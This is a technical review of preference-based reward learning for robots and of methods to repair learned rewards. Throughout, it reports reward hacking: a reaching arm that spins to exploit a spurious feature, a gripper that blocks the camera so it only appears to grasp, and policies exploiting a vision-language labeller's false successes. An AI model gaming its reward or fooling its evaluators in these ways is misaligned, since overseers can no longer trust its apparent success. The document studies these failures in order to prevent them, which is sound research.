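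A stronger training algorithm is riskier, because it may find errors in the reward that a weaker one missed. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about rewards in general. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested it with deliberately flawed hand-written rewards in four environments. They varied the agent's network size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Planning may add to the risk, because an agent that can plan can find high-reward sequences of actions that it has never tried, as the forum post *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out.

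Part of the original appeal of learning a reward was that researchers could reuse it with better algorithms. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists as an advantage that researchers can plug in a more capable agent as algorithms improve. In its main design, though, the user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains. The paper also says that a reward model should be accurate in states the agent has never visited, to encourage it to try good behaviour and deter it from bad behaviour. Researchers cannot establish accuracy in those states from the first policy's return.

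A new robot may visit different states even if it uses the same algorithm. A heavier robot needs different movements to reach the same speed, and the state of a robot with extra joints may not fit the reward network's input. Rewards based on camera images of what happens to an object should transfer more easily. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trained a reward model on video of robot arms opening a door and opening and closing a drawer. Without further adjustment, this model trained new policies on two other tasks about as well as a reward learned for those tasks, or better. It also gave informative rewards for a robot body it had not been trained on. The model learned from demonstrations divided into stages, so rewards learned from comparisons may not transfer as well.

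*PrefO2O* transfers preferences between tasks whose states and actions differ. It uses what it learned from earlier tasks to generate preference labels for the new one, and keeps adapting the reward, rather than freezing it, while the new policy trains. This avoids asking people for more labels, but the generated labels can repeat mistakes from the earlier tasks.

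## Errors that more comparisons can leave in place, and ways to repair a reward

In the retraining tests, new policies often failed in states that few labels covered, so more labels might have helped. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes reward models that failed on three simulated robot-arm tasks despite learning from up to 52,326 comparisons. The models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out answers correctly, but policies trained on them did badly under the true reward. The models still scored these policies higher than policies trained on the true reward.

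### A reaching arm that learned to spin

In the simplest of the three tasks, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward penalizes distance to the target and adds a small penalty for large motor commands. A policy trained on this reward had a true return of −5.6 and succeeded in 82.7% of trials. The table shows results, averaged over three runs, when the reward was learned instead.

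| Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | True return | Success | Learned return | Learned return of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% | −1.1 | −6.0 |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% | −12.0 | −14.9 |
| 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% | 45.0 | 3.4 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 made the reward model more accurate on held-out pairs but made the true return much worse. With the most comparisons, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward was 45.0 for this behaviour and only 3.4 for proper reaching, so the fault was in the learned reward rather than in how well the training algorithm optimised it.

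The teacher saw less behaviour than the number of comparisons suggests. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, made it act at random for between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 episodes. Comparing every pair gives 52,326 labels. The held-out pairs came from 60 more episodes made in the same way, so they could not test how the model would score an arm that spins.

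The true reward does not depend on joint speed, but in the labelled episodes faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward. The model therefore learned a small positive weight on speed. Researchers call such a feature spurious because it accompanies the preferred behaviour without being a reason to prefer it.

A policy can exploit a learned reward that puts even a small weight on an unintended feature. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to the target, in metres, plus 0.05 times the joint speed. If speeds in the labelled episodes stay between 0 and 2, speed changes the reward by at most 0.1 per step, so distance decides most comparisons. But an arm spinning at a speed of 40 earns an extra 2 per step, while moving half a metre closer to the target adds only 0.5.

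To check this explanation, Tien and colleagues measured how the learned reward changed with each input and found the slight positive weight on speed. They also removed inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. Performance improved drastically, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse the policies did.

Removing irrelevant inputs does not help if the model learns the wrong relationship between a relevant input and the reward. In a second task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in nearly all the labelled episodes the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. The resulting policy succeeded in 60.3% of trials, compared with 99.0% for one trained on the true reward. The block-pushing robot's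 reward model had the same kind of error, because it learned that longer pushes are always better.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure "reward confusion" and compares it to a known problem in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents may learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

This failure did not occur on HalfCheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward far above the policy trained on the learned reward. That second policy still ran poorly, but because of a problem in its training.

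### Comparisons of the policy's own behaviour

An obvious remedy is to show the teacher the spinning arm. Tien and colleagues did test comparisons from the policy being trained, in what they call a preliminary exploration. They started with a reward model and a policy trained on the original comparisons, then repeated these steps 50 times:

1. Run the latest policy for ten episodes.
2. Compare each new episode with every original episode and with the other new ones.
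3. Add the labels to the dataset and train the reward model for ten more passes.
4. Train the policy for another 100 iterations.

The learned reward's held-out error stayed very low, but the policy still did badly under the true reward. This is the most direct evidence so far that continued preference queries can fail to keep a learned reward accurate in the states the policy visits.

However, the result does not explain why the queries failed. In the Reacher runs above, the model scored spinning about 42 points higher than reaching. A label favouring reaching would therefore add about 42 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for a pair the model scores equally. Fitting a few such labels should quickly lower the score for spinning. Perhaps the policy then exploited a different error, and another after that. Or the reward may have improved while the policy, which kept its old weights, failed to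 recover. Comparing the learned and true rewards on each round's new episodes would have distinguished between these explanations. The failure may also depend on the task, since exploitation in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues was only temporary as long as new labels were added.

Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy near the labelled behaviour. They trained a second network to distinguish labelled states and actions from the policy's own, and used its output to compute a penalty that they subtracted from the reward. The policies did even worse, apparently because they learned to exploit errors in the second network as well. That network stayed fixed while the policy trained, so a penalty updated during training might still work.

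### Inputs the reward model lacks

Some errors remain because the reward model's inputs leave out what the teacher is judging. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that describe the food. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell to 4.0%. A policy that also could not observe the food succeeded in 99.0% of trials when trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from the policy's missing inputs.

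In a third task, scratching an itch on a person's arm, the reward model had to combine its inputs in a more complicated way. The tool has to touch the right place, move far enough from its last point of contact and not press too hard. The model had all the measurements it needed but did not learn to combine them, even with more comparisons or a larger network. When the researchers added one input recording whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply.

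### A gripper that only seemed to grasp

The teacher can lack information too. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's June 2017 announcement of Christiano and colleagues' method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. People watching the clips approved, and training reinforced this behavior.

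In this case the reward model had correctly learned what the teacher preferred, so more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. Several reward models trained on the same labels would also share the mistake, so choosing queries on which they disagree would not find it.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. The announcement gives no success rates before or after the change, so the example shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Changing the view in other ways, such as adding a second camera angle, might reveal other hidden details, but someone first has to notice that the evaluators are being fooled.

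### Mistakes that depend on the clip

Teachers also make less dramatic mistakes, and these are unlikely to be spread evenly over all queries. B-Pref's error-prone teacher is equally likely to be wrong on every query. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the chance of a mistake depend on the two clips:

$$N(\tau_1, \tau_2) = P(\text{the label is wrong} \mid \text{features of } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2)$$

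For example, a teacher may make more mistakes when two clips look alike, or when one robot moves with much larger torques and looks unstable. B-Pref's teacher is the special case in which $N$ is always 0.1.

Whether more labels help depends on whether the teacher's errors are random or systematic. Suppose a teacher has an independent 30% chance of answering wrongly each time it is asked. Asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer gives the right answer 84% of the time. But if the teacher always misjudges a particular pair, all five answers are wrong.

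Even a few errors can do harm when the dataset is large. In one test by Tien and colleagues, the teacher mislabelled just under 3% of pairs, mostly close ones. More comparisons seemed to make the policies worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed.

### Filtering doubtful labels while behaviour changes

*RIME* adds a filter for wrong labels to PEBBLE. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the filter treats a label as suspect when it strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction.

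The label's loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer, measures the contradiction. If the largest loss on any trusted label is $\rho = 0.2$, the model gives every trusted answer a probability of at least 82%. The opposite answer to one of those queries would then have a probability of at most 18% and a loss of at least 1.7, so labels with losses below about 1.7 look safe.

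This reasoning breaks down when the policy changes, because correct labels about unfamiliar behaviour can also contradict the model. The filter therefore adds a margin that grows with the spread of the losses:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln \rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 3.2 to 2.2. The filter at first accepts any answer the model gave at least a 4% chance, and by the end of training it requires 11%. It drops labels whose loss is between the threshold and 6.9. When the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning the model gave the answer less than a 0.1% chance, the filter reverses the label and keeps it for training.

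*RIME* also trains the reward model to predict the novelty bonus during the exploration phase, so that the filter does not start from a network with random weights. Across five rates of random error up to 30%, with ten runs each, its average return was 838 on Walker and 416 on Quadruped, compared with 692 and 209 for PEBBLE. On Cheetah, the two methods had about the same return.

The filter is risky when a policy is exploiting the reward, because correct labels then contradict the reward model. Suppose the block-pushing robot's learned reward is $6x$ for a push of $x$ metres. A 2-metre push then scores 7.2 points more than a 0.8-metre one. The teacher correctly prefers the shorter push, but this label has a loss of 7.2, so the filter could reverse it and encourage the robot to push too far. A wide margin makes the filter drop fewer correct labels, but the margin narrows during training, even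 though the policy may still be reaching new behaviour.

Five students with no background in robotics labelled 100 queries about a hopper doing backflips. Their answers disagreed with a hand-written reward almost 40% of the time, yet the filtered method learned consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE. Some of those disagreements may not have been mistakes. OpenAI said in its announcement that its own hand-written backflip reward produced a much less elegant flip than human feedback did.

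Li and colleagues tested the same filter with labeling mistakes concentrated on certain pairs. The table shows average returns over five runs with 10% of the labels wrong.

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 848 | 652 | 575 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 777 | 585 | 443 |
| Pairs with very different torques | 905 | 642 | 568 |
| Pairs on which the reward model is nearly undecided | 918 | 550 | 460 |
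| Similar pairs on which the model is also undecided | 762 | 562 | 326 |

When other variants are included, concentrated mistakes led to a lower return than random ones in 83% of comparisons at this error rate. Many of the individual differences are uncertain because the standard deviations range from about 65 to 270. On Walker, several kinds of concentrated mistake were easier to handle than random ones.

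The filter is weak on pairs where the reward model gives each answer a probability near 50%, because either label then has a loss of only about 0.69 and a wrong one passes easily. Entropy sampling selects such pairs, which could make the problem worse. But a real teacher does not know which pairs these are, so mistakes would concentrate there only if people had trouble telling the same clips apart. Li and colleagues leave the study of human errors to future work.

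They also compared the filter with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which tries to detect wrong labels. At least one of these did better than the filter in 94% of the settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RUNE tended to be the most stable. SURF often did worst, perhaps because it uses the reward model's predictions as extra labels, which multiplies the teacher's mistakes.

### Starting from a hand-written reward

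Instead of learning the whole reward from comparisons, a robot can start with a formula and use comparisons to correct it. Hand-written rewards have exploitable flaws, such as the one that let a simulated Walker score full marks on one leg, but much of the formula may still be right. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, adds a learned correction $g$ to the hand-written reward:

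$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction starts at zero. The method also needs a reference policy, which can be mediocre, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and record the same number of episodes from each.
3. Ask the teacher to compare every episode from one policy with every episode from the other.
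4. Fit a new correction to all the labels collected so far.

If the trained policy exploits the reward, its episodes should look clearly worse than the reference policy's despite receiving higher reward. Comparing the two policies' episodes exposes the error without an ensemble of reward models.

#### A loss that prefers to lower scores

A label that contradicts the reward can be satisfied by raising the score of the preferred episode or lowering the score of the other. PBRR favours lowering it, because hand-written rewards often go wrong by paying too much for something. The method sorts the labelled pairs into $D^+$, which the original formula ranks correctly, and $D^-$, which it does not. It then minimises

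$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an episode. The first term is the usual preference loss for the corrected reward. The second discourages changes where the formula was already right. The third discourages changes to the preferred episode in a misranked pair, so most of the correction falls on the episode the teacher rejected. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, which lets the labels override these assumptions.

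In the block example, suppose the hand-written reward is the distance pushed and the reference policy pushes 0.8 metres. The first policy pushes two metres, the teacher prefers the reference, and the correction lowers the score for two-metre pushes. The next policy might push 1.8 metres, which the teacher also rejects. This continues until the robot pushes about 1.2 metres, which has the same true reward as the reference, 0.8.

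The correction may then end before the policy reaches the ideal one-metre push. The teacher prefers a 1.1-metre push to the reference, and the hand-written reward already ranks that pair correctly, so the loss produces no further correction. Comparing the policy's pushes with one another would show that one metre is better still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used half of each batch for comparisons within the current policy. This slowed early learning on two tasks, although it eventually improved results on one of them, and it hurt later performance on a third.

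#### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove one kind of result about the version of their method they tested and another about a variant they did not test. The variant sometimes replaces the usual pair of policies with the pair for which the reward is most uncertain. The result for this variant assumes a small number of states and actions, a true return that is a weighted sum of known features, and a teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average shortfall. An earlier method that learns from scratch has the same bound up to a constant, so the theorem does not show that starting from a hand-written reward saves labels.

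For the tested version, they prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, the teacher has compared every episode the policy can produce with every episode the reference policy can produce. The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, and that reward agrees with every label, so the teacher cannot have preferred any of the reference episodes.

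This proof requires a teacher who never errs and who judges episodes by regret, or how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. It also requires that training always finds the best policy for the current reward. In the experiments, the simulated teacher made random errors and judged by total reward. The guarantee does not cover how many rounds the policy needs to settle, and it is weak if the reference policy is poor. In practice, though, a reference policy with random weights worked about as well as the usual one.

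#### Results against learning from scratch

The tests used the same simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing as the retraining tests, plus a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In all four, the hand-written reward was known to cause problems. The competing method learned a reward from scratch with five reward models and chose queries where those models disagreed most. It could also show the teacher episodes from the reference policy.

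After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than learning from scratch on every task except traffic control, where the two performed equally well. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every other method tested. In a repeat with nine runs per method, no other method did significantly better than PBRR on any task once queries had begun. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase or RUNE's bonus to the method that learned from scratch still left it behind PBRR early on, except in traffic control.

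In the tomato grid, a reward model learned from scratch rewarded the agent, after 1,800 comparisons, whenever it stood on a tomato square, because episodes with more such visits were better. The true reward is given only for the first visit to each tomato, but the agent stayed on one square and collected the learned reward repeatedly. With more comparisons, its performance recovered and then fell again, so stopping at the wrong point would have left a bad policy.

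PBRR's new loss and its method of choosing queries both contributed to its results. With the ordinary preference loss, the correction raised the score of whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy instead of looking for something better. With the new loss but a different way of choosing queries, performance was worse than full PBRR's on every task except traffic control.

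Some of PBRR's advantage comes from starting with a useful hand-written reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced that reward with a random neural network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid. The method also needs many labels by the standards of robot experiments. Each round used 361 comparisons on the grid and in traffic control, 1,521 for insulin dosing and 6,241 for pandemic policy. Those 6,241 comparisons involve only 158 episodes, though, so a person might provide similar information by ranking or scoring the episodes.

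### Residual reward models and FLoRA

*Residual Reward Models* also adds a learned correction to a fixed reward, but tests the idea on robots. The fixed part can be a simple formula, code written by a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. The method builds on PEBBLE, uses the ordinary preference loss and queries the teacher only about the robot's own experience.

The method learned much faster than PEBBLE on simulated robot arms. The researchers trained policies in simulation with scripted labels, then ran them on a physical Franka arm. After 600,000 simulated steps, the policies picked up a block and carried it to a target in 85% of trials, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. The fixed reward also helped when some labels were wrong. On a button-pressing task with 10% wrong answers, success rose from 16.0% with MRN alone to 98.8% with a hand-written distance reward added. With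 15% wrong answers, success reached only 46.0%.

The researchers rescale the fixed reward to a standard deviation of 1 and the correction stays between −1 and 1 per step, so the correction can change the difference between two steps' rewards by at most 2. If the fixed reward scores an exploitative step more than two standard deviations above a good one, no number of labels can reverse their ranking. Ordinary errors are smaller and easier to correct. The method even succeeded when the researchers reversed the sign of the fixed reward, because the correction network receives that reward as an input and can learn to counteract it.

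Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that this approach got stuck on the tomato grid. The hand-written reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and standing on a sprinkler makes them all look watered. Every early policy went to the sprinkler, so the teacher could only choose between routes to it. The labels favoured routes that passed more tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward along the way, but the agent still went to the sprinkler. Querying the current policy's behaviour was not enough because none of its clips showed a better alternative. The robot-arm tasks probably avoided this problem because their fixed rewards led the robot toward the goal.

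*FLoRA* addresses a different problem, in which new labels spoil a reward that already works. In its example, a robot can close a drawer, and a user wants it to do so from the right. After the researchers retrained the whole reward model on 200 scripted comparisons, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow range of states. A policy trained on these rewards avoided the left side but could fail to close the drawer, for example by pushing the table.

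The method freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small matrices to each layer. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs then has 8,192 new numbers to train instead of 65,536. One of the matrices starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged until training on the new labels begins. On the drawer task, the combined score for closing the drawer and doing it in the preferred way was 19.46% higher on average than with the competing methods.

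The added matrices still affect the reward in every state, and the method assumes that the original reward is worth preserving. If that reward already favoured an exploit, a small set of style labels would probably not remove it.

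## A drone trained on human preferences, and labels from vision-language models

Researchers tested most of these repairs with scripted labels in simulation. They test most preference learning for robots the same way, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) attributes this to the cost of asking people. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (and its later version, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*), Merk, Geles and colleagues used a human teacher and flew the resulting policy on a real drone. The drone learned powerloops, continuous vertical circles that turn it upside down at the top.

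### A thousand comparisons of simulated flights

All the training took place in a simulator. A teacher compared pairs of 1.25-second clips, five reward models learned from the answers, and the on-policy algorithm PPO trained the policy. The published settings suggest that the first 200 of the 1,000 labels came at the start and the rest came in batches of ten every 400,000 steps. At that rate, the queries would have lasted for about the whole 30-million-step run, with about 32 policy updates between batches.

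The method, called REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), uses the spread of the five models' predictions when fitting the reward, when rewarding the policy and when choosing queries. To fit the reward, it replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means of the clips' total rewards across the models, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If one clip's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.4, the predicted preference for that clip is 96%. If both standard deviations are 1, it drops to 76%.

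The formula for $s$ assumes that errors at different steps are independent. This is doubtful, since a model that overrates one moment of a loop will probably overrate the next. At the drone's 50 commands per second, a clip has about 62 steps. With a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step, $s$ is 0.39 if the errors are independent and 3.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

If the models agreed completely, the formula would treat any lead as certain. An extra loss term prevents this by pulling the average standard deviation on labelled clips toward 0.05. The overall disagreement on those clips therefore partly reflects the chosen target, although it can still vary between states.

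The policy also receives a bonus when the reward models disagree. At each step, the program draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and the standard deviation of the models' predictions, then adds its absolute value to the reward. The bonus averages 0.8 standard deviations, whereas RUNE's starts at 0.05 and shrinks. The extra loss term keeps the models from agreeing completely, so the drone's bonus never fully disappears.

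The program chooses some of its queries by finding pairs of clips on which the models disagree about the winner. According to the paper's text, these make up a third of all queries, another third are chosen at random, and the rest compare recent flights with older ones. The table of settings instead lists half by disagreement and half at random. Before refitting, the program also tests each model on the new labels and gives the worst one new random weights. This check is useful because the models have not yet trained on the clips that the new labels cover.

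### Results against the standard method

Merk and colleagues compared REC with Preference PPO, a standard method that the PEBBLE experiments called PrefPPO. A scripted teacher gave each method 1,000 labels based on a hand-written reward. This reward favoured speed around a target circle and penalised leaving the circle's plane or giving jerky commands. The table shows true returns, averaged over three runs, under the benchmark's reward for Walker-walk and under the hand-written reward for the powerloop.

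| Training | Walker-walk | Powerloop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the true reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With uncertainty in the loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With the bonus as well | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| With resets as well (REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

On the powerloop, REC reached 88.4% of the return that PPO earned with the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. The paper credits the uncertainty in the loss and the bonus with the largest gains on both tasks. But in its drone results, adding the bonus nearly halved the return until the resets were added too. With three runs and such large standard deviations, the contribution of each part is uncertain.

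The paper reports no reward exploitation. Instead, it describes drones that failed because they explored too little, often never getting past a first half-flip. But each figure in the table is the best evaluation from any point in a run, so a policy that peaked and then began to exploit its reward would still be listed with its peak score.

### One person's labels, and the real flights

In a separate run, a human annotator answered the queries, discarding 64 of the 1,064 pairs as impossible to judge and labelling the rest. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

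Excluding ties, the hand-written reward agreed with the annotator on only 60.7% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The annotator had designed that reward, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding the task. Merk and colleagues argue that people judge qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are hard to put into a formula. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the annotator would label the same pair the same way twice, and some of the disagreement could come from inconsistent labels on close pairs.

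A person watching a clip also cannot see how fast the drone's commands change or how much energy it uses, so a policy trained on human labels could change commands abruptly or waste energy without losing any comparisons. The annotator chose which saved version of the policy to fly, which would have helped screen out visible exploitation but not this kind.

The real drone weighed 220 grams and flew the policies without further training. Policies from all four set-ups, including Preference PPO, completed continuous powerloops, so the flights do not show which method is better. REC also learned a vertical figure-eight from human preferences alone, with the same settings. Every query showed a simulated flight, so these results test transfer from simulation but not continued querying on hardware.

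The same applies to SENIOR's physical tests. Ni and colleagues trained policies in simulation with scripted labels, then ran the best one from each method 20 times on a real arm. QPA's success rate at opening a door fell from 100% in simulation to 30% on the arm, while the rate for SENIOR, built here on MRN, fell from 100% to 85%. Noisy measurements of the object's position could cause such drops even if the learned reward were perfect.

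Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, also transferred policies to a real four-legged robot after learning from scripted labels in simulation. Their method trains a new policy from scratch after every reward update and compares its behaviour with that of earlier policies. In effect, this repeats the retraining test in every round, while the teacher can still correct the result. They expected training from scratch to make clips more varied and easier to tell apart. In a small study with five people and 105 pairs, participants could not decide on about 60% of the most similar pairs.

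### People judging a physical robot as it learns

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) queried people between rounds of training on a physical arm. The arm runs the latest policy, and people compare videos of whole episodes. They judge separate qualities, such as speed, hygiene or how well the robot placed an object, instead of giving one overall preference. The reward model and the policy then train on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats.

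The table compares this method with a baseline that learned from a single overall preference per pair. The baseline received about as many individual judgements, except on the shorts, where matching the number would have cost too much. Success rates come from 20 trials per task.

| Task | Pairs compared by the new method | Robot episodes | Overall preference | Separate qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
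| Set a table | 325 | 270 | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 128 | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 130 | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 250 | 400 | 19% | 81% |

The paper does not report the total labelling time, but each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because one viewing produced several answers.

In the first rounds of folding shorts, people mostly judged whether each fold happened. As the robot improved, they judged wrinkles and the final alignment. Early labels could have taught the reward model little about wrinkles, because the robot could not yet make the folds. This is a good practical reason to keep querying people, although Torne and colleagues did not test what happens if the queries stop after the first round.

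Their policy also has less opportunity to exploit the reward than PEBBLE's, because it learns to imitate recorded episodes, each tagged with its learned scores, rather than searching freely for the actions the reward model rates highest. The researchers then ask it for behaviour with high scores. They argue that combining the qualities into one score would invite more exploitation, but do not measure this. In one table-setting example, the reward learned from overall preferences jumped near the end of the episode, although the robot had not just completed any part of the task.

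Other physical robots have learned from human corrections. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's interventions as preferences while a real arm trains on three tasks, including pressing a bell safely. PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, assumes that the person's action is better than the one it replaced. Across five tasks on a real arm, it raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% and cut training from 81 minutes to 63. Corrections address the current policy's mistakes, but someone has to supervise the robot throughout. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* used only 5 human comparisons for one real-arm task and 10 for another, but the policies learned from recorded data rather than online.

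### SPEAR: asking only what the labeller can answer

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace the person who labels the queries. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare pairs of camera images by progress on a task. The model labeled 40 queries every 10,000 steps throughout training, or about 4,000 per million steps.

The labeller often declines to answer when two images look alike. SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict whether it will answer. The network compares the two images as a whole and also patch by patch, which helps it to notice details such as an open gripper. It keeps learning from each new answer or refusal. The program then scores every candidate pair by

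$$\text{predicted chance of an answer} \times \text{information gain}$$

A pair with an information gain of 0.35 bits and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.07, while a pair with only 0.15 bits but a 90% chance scores 0.135, so SPEAR ranks the second pair higher. SPEAR then picks a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs.

Because an untrained robot makes little progress worth comparing, the vision-language model first generates a simple reward program based on measurable distances, such as the gap between gripper and handle. The policy trains on this warm-up reward as the queries begin. When the policy's return stops improving, training switches to the reward learned from comparisons. To keep the behaviour varied, a random policy also controls the robot for part of some episodes, less often as training goes on.

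On six simulated robot-arm tasks, SPEAR's final success rate averaged 88.9%. RL-VLM-F, which sends random pairs to the same labeller, averaged 65.1%, and PEBBLE with an error-free scripted teacher averaged 51.4%. Since SPEAR beat a method with perfect labels, much of its advantage must come from exploration and the choice of queries. Ablations tested both on a drawer-opening task with a simulated version of the labeller. Exploration with neither the warm-up reward nor the random policy gave 24.8% success, and exploration with both gave 88.3%. Choosing queries only by the reward model's uncertainty gave 21.0%, choosing them only by the chance that the labeller would answer gave 69.7%, and combining the two gave 80.7%.

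The labels required little human effort but were slow to produce. Each query took about 30 seconds, compared with three to five seconds for the contractors in 2017. Without the warm-up reward, SPEAR needed 960 queries and 9.1 hours to reach 30% success on the drawer task, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 queries and 13.6 hours. The two methods received similar numbers of answers, 676 and 729, so SPEAR needed fewer queries mostly because it avoided refusals.

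Wu and colleagues also ran the whole loop on a physical arm, with 20 new queries every 500 steps and a person resetting the objects. The policies converged after 720 comparisons for opening a drawer, 660 for opening a window and 500 for pushing a ball. At about one second per step, each task took roughly three and a half to five hours of robot time, not counting resets and queries. Querying continued during training, but the paper gives no success rates for these runs and doesn't compare them with runs where querying stopped early.

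The camera images also did not show contact force, and the arm could push too hard on a handle. The researchers therefore confined the arm to a safe area and subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever an obstacle blocked a commanded movement.

### Exploiting the labeller's mistakes

More labels do not help when the labeller mistakes a failure for a success, as with the gripper that only seemed to grasp. SPEAR's predictor does not address this problem because it estimates whether the labeller will answer, not whether the answer will be right.

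Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of five vision-language models on pairs of frames from demonstrations. When the frames were one to five apart, the models declined to label 76% of the pairs and were right on 61.5% of the rest. When the frames were 11 to 20 apart, their accuracy was 97.1%. These figures are encouraging for ordinary progress, but a policy that exploits the labeller produces images that falsely look like success, and demonstrations are unlikely to contain many of those.

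Success rates on some tasks fell between the middle and the end of training, which may be a sign of exploitation. RL-VLM-F's success rate fell from 88.2% to 75.4% at pushing a ball and from 81.1% to 69.2% at opening a window. SPEAR's also fell at opening a window, from 94.3% to 84.9%. These drops occurred even though the queries continued throughout training. PEBBLE's success rate at closing a door fell from 91.0% to 73.0% with error-free labels, so labelling mistakes are not the only explanation. The learned returns over the same period would help show whether exploitation occurred, but the paper does not report them.

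Evidence is more direct where a vision-language model scores the robot's behaviour itself. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only such scores. The model often marked the task as complete before the robot had finished, and the policy exploited these errors and never learned the task. Training on real robots could run into similar errors. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a model built for robotics that gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy above the towel where it was meant to place it, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer.

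Comparisons may be somewhat safer than scores, since a labeller that overrates two clips equally can still rank them correctly. They do not help when the labeller cannot tell a false success from a real one.

A few human labels can help catch such errors. *CLIFT* (2026) notes that untuned vision-language models tend to reward superficial progress and miss failures of execution. Its method for humanoid robots has a vision-language model propose several sets of rewards, uses 100 human comparisons of whole episodes to select among them, and then trains a reusable reward model on those selected. The human labels can expose only mistakes that occur in the compared episodes.
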